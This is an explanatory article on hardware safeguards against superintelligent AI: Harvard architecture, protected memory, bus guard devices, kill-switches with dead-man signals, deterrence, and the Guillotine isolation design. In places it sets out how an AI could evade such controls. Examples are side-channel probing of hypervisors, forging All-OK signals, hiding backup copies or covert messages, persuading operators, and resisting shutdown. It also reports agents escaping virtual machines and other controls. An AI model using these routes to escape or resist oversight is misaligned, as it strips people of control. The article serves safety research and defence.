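# Hardware safeguards against a superintelligent AI: Harvard architecture, updatable read-only memory and kill-switches

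## What the proposals are and the hardware they rely on

Hardware safeguards against superintelligent AI are proposed ways to constrain such a system through its processors, memory and power supply. A superintelligence (often called ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans in most skills, including computer security and persuasion. Much AI safety work uses training to shape an AI's behaviour. The hardware proposals rely instead on the fact that an AI is software and needs a machine to run on. Designers would try to build that machine so that the software cannot change its own limits or prevent its shutdown.

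A program that can modify itself can also modify any limit written into its code. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, therefore want to put the safety measures in the environment around the AI's code, where the code cannot reach them. Computers already have one such measure, the power button. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, consider whether it would work on an AGI, an AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. They think it is a mistake to assume that cutting the power will always be enough, because an AI that understands its situation could look for ways around the button. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* also points out that the strongest systems run across many computers at once, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down.

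### How a processor runs a program

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, determines which operation it specifies, carries it out and stores any result. *The von Neumann Architecture*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Systems*, calls this the fetch-decode-execute-store cycle. A counter inside the processor, called the program counter, holds the address of the next instruction.

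Take a toy machine with five memory cells. Three hold a program and two hold numbers.

| Cell | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | Load the number in cell 3 |
| 1 | Add the number in cell 4 |
| 2 | Store the result in cell 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 |

The counter starts at 0, so the processor fetches cell 0 and loads a 2. The counter moves to 1, and the processor adds 5 and gets 7. The counter moves to 2, and the processor writes the 7 into cell 4, over the old 5.

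If one digit changes so that cell 2 reads "store the result in cell 0", the result of the sum, 7, overwrites the first instruction. Memory stores both instructions and data as numbers, so the next time the program runs, the processor will fetch the 7 and carry out whatever instruction has that code.

This is the von Neumann architecture, in which instructions and data share one memory. It is named after John von Neumann, who described it in a 1945 report on the EDVAC computer. Dive into Systems' *The Origin of Modern Computing Architectures* describes it as making no distinction between instructions and data. Lecture slides in the University of New Hampshire's *Basic Computer Architecture* list storing an integer and later interpreting it as an instruction among the "tricky things" the design allows. This is useful because it lets programs modify, move or even generate other programs, according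 to the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm*. Any computer that installs an app relies on it. Attackers have also long used it to break into computers, by sending something that looks like data and getting the machine to run it.

The Harvard architecture gives the same toy program two memories with separate wiring. The instructions occupy cells 0 to 2 of one memory, and the numbers occupy cells 0 and 1 of the other. An order to store something in cell 0 now always refers to *data* cell 0, because the circuit that stores results has no wires to the instruction memory. The stray 7 overwrites a number but leaves the program intact. The design's main attraction was speed, more than security. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), a guide to machine learning for device physicists, explains that a von Neumann processor has to wait while instructions and data take turns on one pathway. A Harvard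 processor avoids that bottleneck, which helps explain its use in signal processors and small embedded chips.

Many general-purpose computers use what *Bridging the Band Gap* calls a modified Harvard architecture, with separate caches (small, fast memories next to the processor) for instructions and data but a single address space behind them. For the purpose of keeping data from becoming code, such a machine is still a von Neumann machine, because a program can write bytes into the shared memory and later fetch them as instructions. Pawson (2022), in *The Myth of the Harvard Architecture*, questions whether the term names a real architecture at all, and says chip designers coined it decades after the Harvard machines. "Use a Harvard architecture" is therefore an incomplete specification, because safety depends on whether any route leads from the data side to the instruction side.

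### Memory that the running system cannot write

Read-only memory (ROM) is memory that the running processor can read but not write. Firmware is the low-level program stored inside a device that starts and controls the hardware, usually before any operating system loads. It is a tempting target because whoever changes it can affect everything that runs above it. Babcock and colleagues say that an AI under test should never have device access that would let it rewrite firmware, because researchers could not then be sure of restoring the machine to a clean state after the test.

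*Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) describes a working example of ROM used for security, though on a far smaller scale than an AI. A checking program on a small embedded processor lets an outside party confirm what the device's memory contains. The program and its secret key are stored in ROM, so no software on the device can alter them. An added circuit monitors the processor's signals and, if it detects a violation of the security rules, resets the processor before the next instruction.

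ROM protects only the code and data stored in it. A von Neumann processor with some of its code in ROM can still fetch other instructions from ordinary memory, so an intruder may not need to change the protected code. The protection is much stronger if the processor can fetch instructions *only* from ROM. The set of instructions it can run is then fixed, though their order and the values they operate on still depend on the data.

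Mistakes in permanently fixed code cannot be corrected. Updatable read-only memory is meant to avoid this problem. The running system cannot write to it, but someone can replace its contents through a separate, guarded route. The update path is everything involved in such a change: the people who write the new code, the people who approve it, the cryptographic keys, the servers and the cables. An AI that cannot write to the memory might still influence some part of the update path.

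### What a present AI system physically is

Unlike the toy program, which was mostly instructions, a modern AI system is mostly data. A neural network stores what it has learned as weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) uses the example of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, that comes to about 810 gigabytes. Operators load the weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips (typically GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, and split a large model across several of them.

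A relatively small inference program runs on this hardware. It multiplies the input by the weights, layer after layer, to produce each piece of output, and its instructions are the same for every request. The system also keeps a working context, which includes the text so far and intermediate results. According to Mickens and colleagues, caches in the accelerators' memory hold the intermediate results. Ordinary processors (CPUs) pass requests to the accelerators and manage the model's access to databases and other outside services. A busy service may run several replicas of the model at once, and an operator can start another from the weights, which are also stored as files.

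The processor treats the weights as data, so loading a different set produces a different AI without changing any instruction in the inference program. A Harvard machine with its program in ROM would therefore freeze the inference program but not the weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Engineers could write-protect the weights as well, and Mickens and colleagues want to stop the model from modifying the memory that holds them. The working context, however, has to stay writable for the system to work. A commenter in *unchangeable code possible*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that changeable data and a fixed machine to act on it are enough to build an interpreter, a program that treats data as commands.

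The other consequence is that cutting the power erases the working context and the weights in accelerator memory but leaves the stored files. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy conclude that an AI's memory defines it, and that a switch that only cuts the power leaves the AI able to restart from disk.

### The three families of safeguard

The proposals fall into three families: separating instructions from data, write-protecting critical code, and stopping the hardware. Devices in the third family are loosely called kill-switches, a term used here for any mechanism meant to stop an AI by acting on its hardware, power, network or stored copies. A dead-man switch triggers when an expected "all is well" signal fails to arrive. A chip off-switch is a circuit inside an AI chip that stops the chip working unless it holds a valid operating licence, which is a cryptographically signed permission that expires.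 The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such chips in 2024, according to Axios. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into each chip to enforce the licence.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | What it should prevent | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | A processor's memories and the wiring between them | Data becoming instructions that the processor runs | Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, for guard devices; Mickens and colleagues, in a related form, for the AI's own processors |
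| Write-protecting critical code, with or without a guarded update route | The memory that holds firmware or guard software | An AI rewriting the code that limits it | Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, for guard devices; Babcock and colleagues, for firmware |
| Stopping the hardware | Chips, power, network cables, stored copies | An AI continuing to run after people decide to stop it | Wittkotter and Yampolskiy; Mickens and colleagues; the Center for a New American Security and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, for licensed chips |

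### Guard devices and the AI's own hardware

Some of the safeguards in the table harden a guard device, a small separate computer that checks or restricts the main one. Others restrict the processors and memory on which the AI itself runs. The table does not separate the two kinds, but the difference matters a good deal for the evidence.

Engineers have long used guard devices, which they call watchdogs. A basic watchdog sends a component a request and raises an alarm if no answer arrives in time. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023), a paper on high-performance chips in safety-critical equipment, says that engineers generally expect a watchdog to be independent of the component it monitors, for instance with its own clock and power supply. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's watchdogs also sit on the data connection between the main processor and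 its storage or network, and have their own Harvard design.

Mickens and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their guard software runs on its own processor cores, with memory that is not wired to the AI's cores. The guard also locks the memory settings of the AI's cores, so the model cannot create new blocks of executable memory or write to existing ones. Like a Harvard machine, this lock prevents the injection of new code, but it uses access rules in the memory hardware instead of two physically separate memories.

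A guard device is easier to protect than the AI's own hardware because it can run a short program that rarely changes. Engineers can inspect such a program line by line or even prove properties of it mathematically. Results from small embedded processors are therefore fairly good evidence about guard devices, but much weaker evidence about the AI's hardware, which has to run an enormous and varied workload, write to memory constantly and be fast enough to be worth paying for.

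A watchdog with perfectly protected code will still let a harmful action through if the action looks harmless. Mickens and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their design gives a misbehaviour detector a reliable way to observe the AI and act on it, but treats the detector itself as a black box.

### What the safeguards are up against

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy use a very severe threat model, or set of assumptions about the attacker. Their ASI can find and exploit flaws in any software, modify compiled programs at will and steal any encryption key that a main processor has handled. It can also blackmail, bribe and manipulate people. But it must obey the laws of nature, and they assume that human experts could in principle accomplish whatever it does, given enough time (potentially centuries).

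That limit makes hardware safeguards appealing, since skill at finding bugs can't create a wire where none exists. However, the laws of nature apply to the actual chip, which may behave differently from its design diagram. Babcock and colleagues cite RowHammer, an effect in which an ordinary-looking computation disturbs memory cells and corrupts their contents. Researchers have triggered it using JavaScript in a web browser.

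People are the other weak point, since someone has to hold the keys and approve the updates. Babcock and colleagues point to role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and talked other players into releasing him, although they had money at stake. Others repeated the result. These games were played among humans, so they do not measure what a superintelligence could do, but they make it hard to treat the human operator as the secure part of the system.

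Nobody is known to have built a superintelligence, so all the evidence on whether these safeguards would work is indirect, as Mickens and colleagues concede about their own design. It consists of research on attacks against ordinary computers, the behaviour of present AI systems, and argument. The attack research is better evidence that a safeguard would fail than that it would work, because a superintelligence could presumably break any type of safeguard that human attackers have broken, and might also break those that have withstood human attackers for years. Incidents with present systems provide a little evidence. Axios reports that OpenAI overhauled its emergency response after its agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a good reason to take escape seriously, but it does not show whether write-protected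 memory would have withstood the agents.

### Three positions and four disputes

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy are the most hopeful, holding that hardware could contain even a superintelligence, given enough preparation and redundancy. Babcock et al. and Mickens et al. more modestly treat hardware as one layer among several, valuable because each of the others may fail. The most pessimistic view is that a superintelligence would get past the hardware too. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy report that many AI researchers seem to believe this, particularly about off-switches, though those researchers agree less on how it would happen. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also holds that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but it treats security features in chips as highly valuable for stopping anyone from building one.

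The disagreement comes down to four technical questions:

- Does separating instructions from data constrain a neural network, when everything the network has learned is data?
- Can people update protected memory without giving the AI a way in?
- Could licensing circuits inside AI chips withstand a determined effort to bypass them, and would they stop an AI or only its owner?
- Can a kill-switch act quickly enough, and reach every copy?

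## The case that hardware could hold even a superintelligence

Two published arguments seem to rule out holding a superintelligence. Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that people could not control a self-modifying superintelligence, and Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that people could not contain a superintelligence. The second argument comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a computer can solve in principle. Suppose a perfect checker could decide whether running any given program would ever harm people. For any harmless program P, someone could write a second program that runs P and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

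Wittkotter and Yampolskiy answer that both proofs assume the safety features are inside the AI's own code and that somebody has to predict what the AI will do. They think the proofs don't apply to measures in the AI's surroundings. That seems right for simple measures. A memory chip without a write connection can't be written to, so nobody has to predict what the AI would try to write. But a device that has to tell harmful actions from harmless ones must make the kind of judgement the proofs are about, and it will sometimes get it wrong. The design includes both kinds of device.

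Their central hypothesis is that a superintelligence would have a lasting advantage in anything complex, but that a simple device placed out of its reach could cancel much of that advantage. They don't expect any single measure to work perfectly, so they rely on overlapping measures in case one fails. In their view, how much redundancy is enough is a political and financial decision. They think a kill-switch inside the AI's own software, like one Google was developing in 2016, is useful only while the AI's influence stays on one device, because a superintelligence could disable the switch or run a copy of itself elsewhere.

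### Keys that the main processor never sees

The guard devices in this design would have to receive updates and lists of approved software over a network that the AI may already control. Encryption makes that possible as long as the AI does not have the keys. If it had them, it could carry out a man-in-the-middle attack, placing itself between a guard device and its server and sending forged messages to both.

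Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that the AI can steal any key a main processor has handled. They would therefore put all keys in key safes, hardware components that never release a key in readable form, and have separate chips do the encrypting and decrypting. These chips might use a Harvard architecture. Wittkotter is the sole author of a 2021 workshop paper on the encryption scheme, *WaC: Trustworthy Encryption and Communication in an IT Ecosystem with Artificial Superintelligence*.

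Unusually, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would hide public keys too. In ordinary internet encryption, anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner of the matching private key can decrypt it, so publishing the public key is normally harmless. But they worry that an AI could write a program that imitates an encryption chip. If only genuine chips ever receive the keys, starting in the factory, an imitation has no keys to use. The scheme doesn't fit current web encryption, though they think small changes to the existing protocols would be enough.

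They also plan for break-ins to key safes. A service would have many equivalent secret keys instead of one, and each device would hold only a few of them. Suppose a service has a thousand keys and a laptop's key safe holds five. If that laptop uses any other key, somebody has broken into a key safe. This check would presumably miss an AI that stole the laptop's five keys and used only those, and Wittkotter and Yampolskiy concede that an eavesdropper might go unnoticed.

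Almost everything else depends on the key safes. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy consider reliable guard devices almost inconceivable without them. They propose protecting the stored keys with physically unclonable functions, which are circuits whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips, so even an exact copy of the design produces different output. This makes a chip hard to duplicate, but it is weaker support for the claim that a superintelligence could never extract a key from the original.

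### Guard devices on the data bus

A computer's main processor exchanges data with the disks and network hardware over a data bus, the shared wiring between them. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would put their guard devices on the bus because software running on the processor has no other route to those components. They think manufacturers could add guards to most existing computers through a modified cable or connector.

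The guard for executable files controls a drive that holds all the programs, scripts and configuration files, and the main processor cannot access that drive directly. When the processor needs a program, the guard computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file even slightly. It checks the hash against a server's list of approved hashes, and it stores part of that list locally. The guard lets the file into the computer's working memory only if its hash is on the list. The guard also fetches software updates itself, so the main processor never handles them.

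The advantage of this arrangement is that the guard doesn't have to recognise malicious code, because it treats every unknown program as malicious. Even if a superintelligence wrote a virus that no human expert could understand, the guard would block it because it is not on the list. Programs that the AI writes for legitimate purposes are also restricted. The AI has to deposit them in a central repository, and once certified they may run only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the device.

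But a matching hash only shows that a file is the approved one. Somebody still has to decide whether that file is harmless, and anyone who can add an entry to the server's list can get software past every guard that relies on it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also assume that a superintelligence consists of executable code. In a present-day system, the approved inference program would pass the check whatever weights somebody loaded, unless the guard checked the weight files too.

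The design has guards for other parts of the computer:

- A content guard handles documents and other user files. Every request to create, read, change or delete one goes through it, which should make ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) easy to spot.
- A network guard compares incoming and outgoing data with formats that the makers of websites and apps have declared, and flags or blocks data that doesn't match.
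- A processor guard freezes the main processor for a millisecond without warning. It then searches the processor's cache and working memory for programs that the AI has modified, and for signs that a program has secretly used the network, the disk or the audio and video hardware.

These guards are partly meant to make a hidden AI easier to detect. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think it would be very hard, and probably impossible, to find a superintelligence among billions of ordinary digital activities, so they want to make AIs use separate file formats and network protocols. If an AI broke this rule by storing its data in a format people use, the guard would secretly report it to an outside recorder.

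This is much harder than comparing two hashes, because a message can match a declared format perfectly and still carry hidden information in its word choice or timing. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect their tools for detecting rule violations to produce both false alarms and misses, and hope that further evidence will resolve these cases.

The guards also need protection. The main processor can neither read nor write a guard's software, and an outside system checks the software's hash to confirm that it is intact. A guard may request data from the processor, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy write that "the received data are passive and they could never turn into instructions", because the guard has a Harvard architecture. If the instruction and data memories are fully separate, received data cannot introduce new code, though an attacker might still misuse the instructions already there.

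Another worry is that an AI might already have helped to design the guard's processor and left a backdoor in it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest publishing the hardware design, as the developers of the open processor standard RISC-V do, so that many experts can keep checking it. Experts would still need some way to confirm that the factory built the published design.

### The kill signal

Because the guards may not keep every computer free of the AI, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy plan for the worst case, in which it is already on every device. They want to be able to remove it from all of them at once.

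The proposal is to target memory, because the AI could restart from a stored copy. The AI would even keep its power, processors and network connection for a time, because using them would reveal where it is and could lead its pursuers to storage they didn't know about. Destroying the devices would also work, but it is a last resort because people need their computers.

The switch is a hardware component that every device would have to contain, possibly as part of one of the guards. It would work like this:

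1. A trigger reaches the device as a worldwide radio broadcast or a message over the internet. Alternatively, a dead-man switch inside the device triggers because the regular "All-OK" signal has stopped.
2. The device immediately enters a safe mode, which can lock the virtual machine where AI software runs. Its owner should notice no difference.
3. The device clears the AI's code and data from its memory. People could also leave this for later, so that the first signal only freezes AI activity around the world.
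4. The device stays in safe mode to keep the AI from returning. It can also serve as a honeypot, a decoy that watches for network traffic from any AI that has survived nearby.

People could aim the same signal at one particular AI and leave others running.

The design includes a dead-man switch because the people who control the trigger are vulnerable. Elon Musk has suggested that an AI could kill them. Hugo de Garis, who wrote a book about a future war over godlike machines, has suggested that someone could bribe people to sabotage the switches. If the operators were killed, the All-OK signal would stop, which would trigger the shutdown. Tampering with the switch should also trigger it. Bribery is harder to deal with because a bribed operator could keep sending the signal.

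Wittkotter and Yampolskiy warn that an AI with the right keys could put the human decision-makers out of action and then transmit a fake All-OK signal, and nobody would suspect anything. They therefore call key safes indispensable for distributing the kill signal. They discuss this in *Kill-Switch for Artificial Superintelligence*, a companion paper that they list as unpublished. *An Open Response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, quotes passages from it.

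The companion paper makes other large assumptions. It assumes that people can send signals that all devices will recognise as genuine, that they notice early warning signs and have hardened their infrastructure, and that their governments have an agreed and secure way of deciding to send the signal. Even under these assumptions, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy describe a global switch-off as a "large-scale, war-like action", in which drones might have to search for and destroy devices. The critique disputes most of these assumptions.

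The other demanding requirement is that every new device in every country have the switch. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want laws that allow any device without one to be destroyed during an emergency. They acknowledge that older computers and loose storage, such as thumb drives and CDs, are a problem. They would also restrict the AI's unsupervised access to living matter and nanomaterials, in case it could store itself there. They think the AI will eventually run out of hiding places if people prepare thoroughly and cleaned devices stay clean.

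Current practice is far from this. Axios describes an "Agent Kill Switch" that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, had developed by September 2026. It can halt a request, a session, an agent or a company's account.

### Shelters and deterrence

Ideally nobody would ever send the kill signal. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want it mainly as a threat, which would give a superintelligence a reason to obey the law whatever its own values are.

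They pair the threat of termination with an incentive to cooperate. Governments would run shelters, protected storage where each cooperating AI could keep a private, encrypted copy of itself. The 2021 version of *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* explains that a kill signal would eliminate the rogue AIs, while the cooperating ones would survive in the shelters under human control. An AI in hiding would then have a reason to come forward and register. Termination might not be final, because people could later revive an AI from its stored copy.

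A simple inequality shows how the parts fit together. Let *q* be the probability, in the AI's own estimate, that people manage to destroy it if it attacks. Let *B* be what it gains from a successful attack, *L* what it loses by being destroyed, and *C* what it gets by cooperating. Deterrence works on a calculating AI if

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* < *C*.

The kill-switch is meant to raise *q*, and the shelters raise *C*. Suppose *B* and *L* are both 100 and *C* is 10. The AI will then cooperate if it puts its chance of destruction above 45%. If it has hidden a backup in some forgotten device, so that losing the other copies reduces *L* to 10, that threshold rises to about 82%. Incomplete coverage therefore weakens deterrence in two ways, since a hidden copy lowers both the chance of destroying the AI and the AI's loss if it is caught.

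The people holding the switch also have to be willing to use it. If hospitals and power grids depended on the AI, governments might hesitate to shut it down, and the AI could exploit this. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy therefore want every service that an AI creates to have a basic version that works without the AI. They also want many separate AIs instead of one dominant AI, each identifiable by its own keys and required to report the others' offences. Human investigators would check samples of activity and keep the results to themselves. They would occasionally offer a pardon for a full confession, and an AI that left out an offence they already knew about would face termination.

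If humanity died out, the All-OK signal would stop and the dead-man switches would eliminate the AI too. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy call this a "Mutual Survival Interest".

Deterrence depends on the AI wanting to survive. They cite an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a superintelligence need not care about self-preservation because it did not go through natural selection. They answer that nobody can know this beforehand, so it is safer to assume that an AI would fiercely resist being switched off. That assumption is cautious when designing a kill-switch but optimistic when relying on deterrence, because if the AI is indifferent to its own destruction, *L* is zero, and the threat deters it only to the extent that being destroyed would stop it from achieving something else.

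Wittkotter and Yampolskiy acknowledge other gaps. When they wrote, no software had learned to understand deterrence on its own, and an AI that didn't understand the threat would ignore it. If criminals or a government used a superintelligence as a weapon, the threat would have to deter those people instead. An AI that did understand the threat would try to disable the switch, acquire the means to destroy humanity as a counter-threat, or build itself a refuge beyond human reach. They think its easiest option would be to influence public opinion until people gave up the switch voluntarily, which no key safe or guard device would prevent.

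They report no prototype and no test of the system. They judge that keeping an AI vulnerable is technically the easiest of their goals, but they support this only by argument. The argument is strongest for individual parts, such as a guard that blocks unlisted programs, because these are simple and do not depend on guessing the AI's intentions. It is weakest for the worldwide switch, which needs near-universal installation and political agreement as well as working hardware.

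### Limits that apply to any intelligence

A newer argument for optimism doesn't require a worldwide switch. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* summarises their 2025 report for RAND, an American research organisation. They dispute the idea that a superintelligence would be practically omnipotent. They argue that, however clever it is, there are things it cannot compute in the available time, learn from the information it has, or do to the physical world. They hypothesise that engineers could use these limits to build reliable safeguards.

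They borrow their method from security engineering. It starts with primitives, which are building blocks based on mathematics or physics. Protocols specify how the blocks work together, and practices keep the result usable for people. A threat model states exactly what the attacker can do. Treating a superintelligence as an extreme threat model lets engineers ask which defences would survive a given set of abilities.

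Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate this with a story in which Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to intercept. At first AIvan can find stored keys. Its assumed abilities grow until it can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob add defences in response. They move their keys offline, use Faraday shielding (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), and switch to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a key made of truly random digits that they use only once.

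The one-time pad is the clearest case of a limit that intelligence cannot overcome. Suppose Alice's message is 1011 and her random key is 1101. She compares them digit by digit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, which gives 0110. Bob has the same key and reverses the process. AIvan intercepts 0110 and tries to work backwards. If the message was 0000, the key must have been 0110. If the message was 1111, the key must have been 1001. Each of the 16 possible messages corresponds to exactly one key, and all 16 keys were equally likely. The intercepted text therefore tells AIvan nothing about which message Alice sent. In symbols, for any message *m* and intercepted text *c*,

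P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*).

More computing power would not help, because the answer isn't in the data.

Most encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because nobody has proved that an attacker has to try the keys one after another. A common type of key has 256 binary digits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A machine that tried 10³⁰ of them every second would need more than 10³⁹ years to go through them all, but a superintelligence might find a shortcut that human mathematicians have missed. Post-quantum encryption has the same weakness, which is presumably why Alice and Bob end up using the pad.

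The pad works only if the key is truly random, secret and as long as the message, and Alice and Bob must somehow share it beforehand. A camera behind Bob's chair would defeat it. The pad also hides a message without proving who sent it, so a kill signal would need an authentication code as well. Some authentication codes offer similarly strong guarantees, provided their keys stay secret.

The example therefore suggests that people could keep a secret from a superintelligence, as Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's key safes and guard devices require. It gives much less support to the idea that people could confine a superintelligence to a machine. A running AI needs its weights and working context in usable form, so encryption does little to restrict what it does with them.

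Many existing safeguards have also failed against human attackers. Air-gapping, which means keeping a computer off every outside network, did not protect Iran's uranium enrichment plant from Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. Faraday shielding is no use if somebody carries a phone inside or a message out. Encryption fails when a person hands over the key. If humans could get past these measures, it would be odd to expect them to stop something far more capable by default.

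Vermeer and Heitzenrater concede that perfect containment may never exist, and they do not claim that hardware safeguards would hold a superintelligence. They aim instead for each additional layer to make the attacker use more time, computing power or energy, and to give defenders a better chance of noticing the attack. They apply the same reasoning to people, because an AI's attempt to persuade someone might fail and expose it.

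The value of delaying an attack depends on what the defenders can do with the extra time. Stuxnet had already damaged equipment by the time it was discovered. A superintelligence that worked thousands of times faster than its opponents might need only an afternoon to get past a safeguard that would take humans months. Its speed would help less when the delay comes from a physical process, such as waiting for a person to unlock a door or a factory to deliver a part, so safeguards of that kind are probably more dependable.

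The plan could also take years to carry out, because security engineers would have to examine and re-examine an enormous amount of equipment, including power stations, water systems and weapons. If AI abilities rose quickly, most of this work might not be done before an attack. But defences around the things an AI could damage would work regardless of who had built the AI or what its purpose was. A power station that could resist a rogue superintelligence could also resist one that a criminal had downloaded and stripped of its safety training.

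In another RAND analysis, however, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools would probably not reliably counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. Specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI remain speculative and could create new risks, including loss of control over those programs. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy also think that reliably detecting a superintelligence on existing, unprepared devices is most likely impossible. Their case depends on manufacturers building the safeguards into the world's computers before a superintelligence exists.

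## The case for hardware as one layer of containment

Supporters of layered containment want to use hardware to contain a single AI in a single data centre, while its owners still control the machines. Unlike a worldwide kill signal, which would deal with an AI that has already spread, this approach doesn't need every country to cooperate. In their view, the hardware doesn't have to be unbeatable either, as long as it fails for different reasons than training, monitoring and software limits do.

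Even an unreliable layer can help. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI's training has failed and it will try to escape, and the hardware would stop half of all attempts. The hardware then reduces the chance of escape to 5%. Adding a second training method that failed in exactly the same cases as the first would leave the chance of escape at 10%.

### What a container has to do

Babcock and colleagues described this kind of containment in 2016, for researchers who have to test an AGI before they know what it can do. Their example is an AGI whose only aim is a high score in the video game *Super Mario Brothers*. The AGI would treat bugs in the game as part of its world and use them. Human players have already used such bugs to run their own code on the console, which lets them reach a score of 2³¹ − 1, the largest the game can store. If the software that reports the score to the AGI can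 handle larger numbers, the AGI could do even better by breaking out of the simulated console into the computer that runs it. It might then discover the internet and many other Mario games with low scores.

The AGI in this story never becomes hostile, and its developers might learn of the danger only by running the test. Babcock and colleagues therefore want a container, a modified version of the software beneath the AGI, that meets six requirements:

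- **No unintended inputs or outputs.** Besides the internet, this covers radio interference, deleted files that are still on a disk, and anything the AGI could store in one test and read in the next.
- **Trustworthy logs.** The AGI cannot alter the records of what it did, or what a programmer sees when inspecting it.
- **Reliable checks.** Tripwires stop the AGI if it misbehaves, and it can neither remove them nor examine them in detail.
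- **Reproducible runs.** The same inputs always give the same result, so researchers can repeat and study suspicious behaviour.
- **Secure reset.** Researchers can return the hardware to a clean state after a test.
- **Isolated tests.** Experiments that share hardware or run at the same time cannot communicate.

An air gap does little to meet most of the six requirements. It doesn't protect the logs, for instance, and engineers may connect a cable anyway to get around a technical problem. No software available in 2016 met all six. Babcock and colleagues proposed stacking several imperfect barriers, so that the AGI could attack an outer one only after breaking the one inside it. Intrusion detectors would report the first break, and the developers could shut the AGI down before it got further. The AGI's outputs are a weak point because they can bypass layers. An image it makes for a researcher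 might contain a hidden message or exploit a flaw in the program that displays it.

They also grade containment by the burden it imposes. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, and medium containment noticeably slows the AGI or its development. Heavy containment severely limits the AGI's usefulness, for example by letting it answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016, but probably not for an AGI that could improve itself.

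### Why an ordinary hypervisor is not enough

Cloud companies already confine untrusted software with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several isolated virtual machines. Hypervisors have bugs, and AI agents have begun to find them. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have escaped from virtual machines and from containers, a lighter kind of software isolation.

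Mickens and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even to a hypervisor without bugs. An ordinary processor core runs both the hypervisor and the software it confines. Access rules stop the confined software from reading the hypervisor's memory, but both programs leave traces in the same caches and in the circuits that predict the next instruction. The confined software can learn about the hypervisor by timing its own operations, which is known as using a side channel. Mickens and colleagues worry that an AI could do this to work out how its confinement operates and then plan an escape.

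### What Guillotine separates

Guillotine removes most of this shared circuitry by keeping the guard's "hypervisor cores" apart from the AI's "model cores", down to their caches. The control wiring runs only from the hypervisor cores to the model cores. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, advance it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also wipe the model core's caches, in case the AI has hidden information there for later use.

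The lock that keeps the AI from adding executable code is the most familiar part, since Apple uses a similar mechanism to protect the core of its operating systems. Mickens and colleagues think it is cheap to build, because the memory hardware only has to store the boundaries of the permitted regions. They would use it mainly to stop an AI from rewriting itself to become more capable.

The AI still needs graphics chips, disks and a network, but it cannot operate them directly. A model core writes its request into a small area of memory shared with a hypervisor core, then signals that core. The hypervisor core examines the request, operates the device itself and puts the answer in the same area. A limiter prevents the AI from overwhelming the hypervisor core with signals.

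That shared area is probably the AI's best route to the guard, whose software has to process whatever the AI writes there. Mickens and colleagues therefore want engineers to keep the guard software small and prove mathematically that it has no memory errors, as researchers have done for seL4, a small operating-system core. Such a proof would not cover flaws in the chip.

The protection of graphics chips is a bigger gap. These chips do most of a neural network's arithmetic, yet Mickens and colleagues treat them as devices behind the guard and describe their internal protection in far less detail than that of the ordinary processors. Babcock and colleagues had earlier warned that graphics chips have very complex firmware and can share memory with the host computer without the protections that ordinary processors have. Sending every request to these chips through the guard would also take time,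 and nobody has measured how much.

### How Guillotine restricts the network

All network traffic passes through the guard, which encrypts it and presents a certificate from an AI regulator. The certificate indicates to the computer at the other end that it may be communicating with a dangerous AI. Guillotine guards reject connections from each other to stop the AIs behind them from working together to improve themselves. The AIs could presumably still leave messages for each other on an ordinary website, and the guards would have to recognise those messages to block them.

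Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which Mickens directs, calls Guillotine "air-gapped". In normal operation, however, the AI has filtered access to the outside world.

### The physical fail-safes

If the electronic barriers fail, Guillotine can cut off the machines physically. It has six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens | How people reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The AI works normally under the guard's rules | Not needed |
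| Probation | The guard restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs | Lift the restrictions |
| Severed | The AI loses all inputs and outputs, but its cores stay on so that people can examine it | Restore access |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables | Reconnect the cables |
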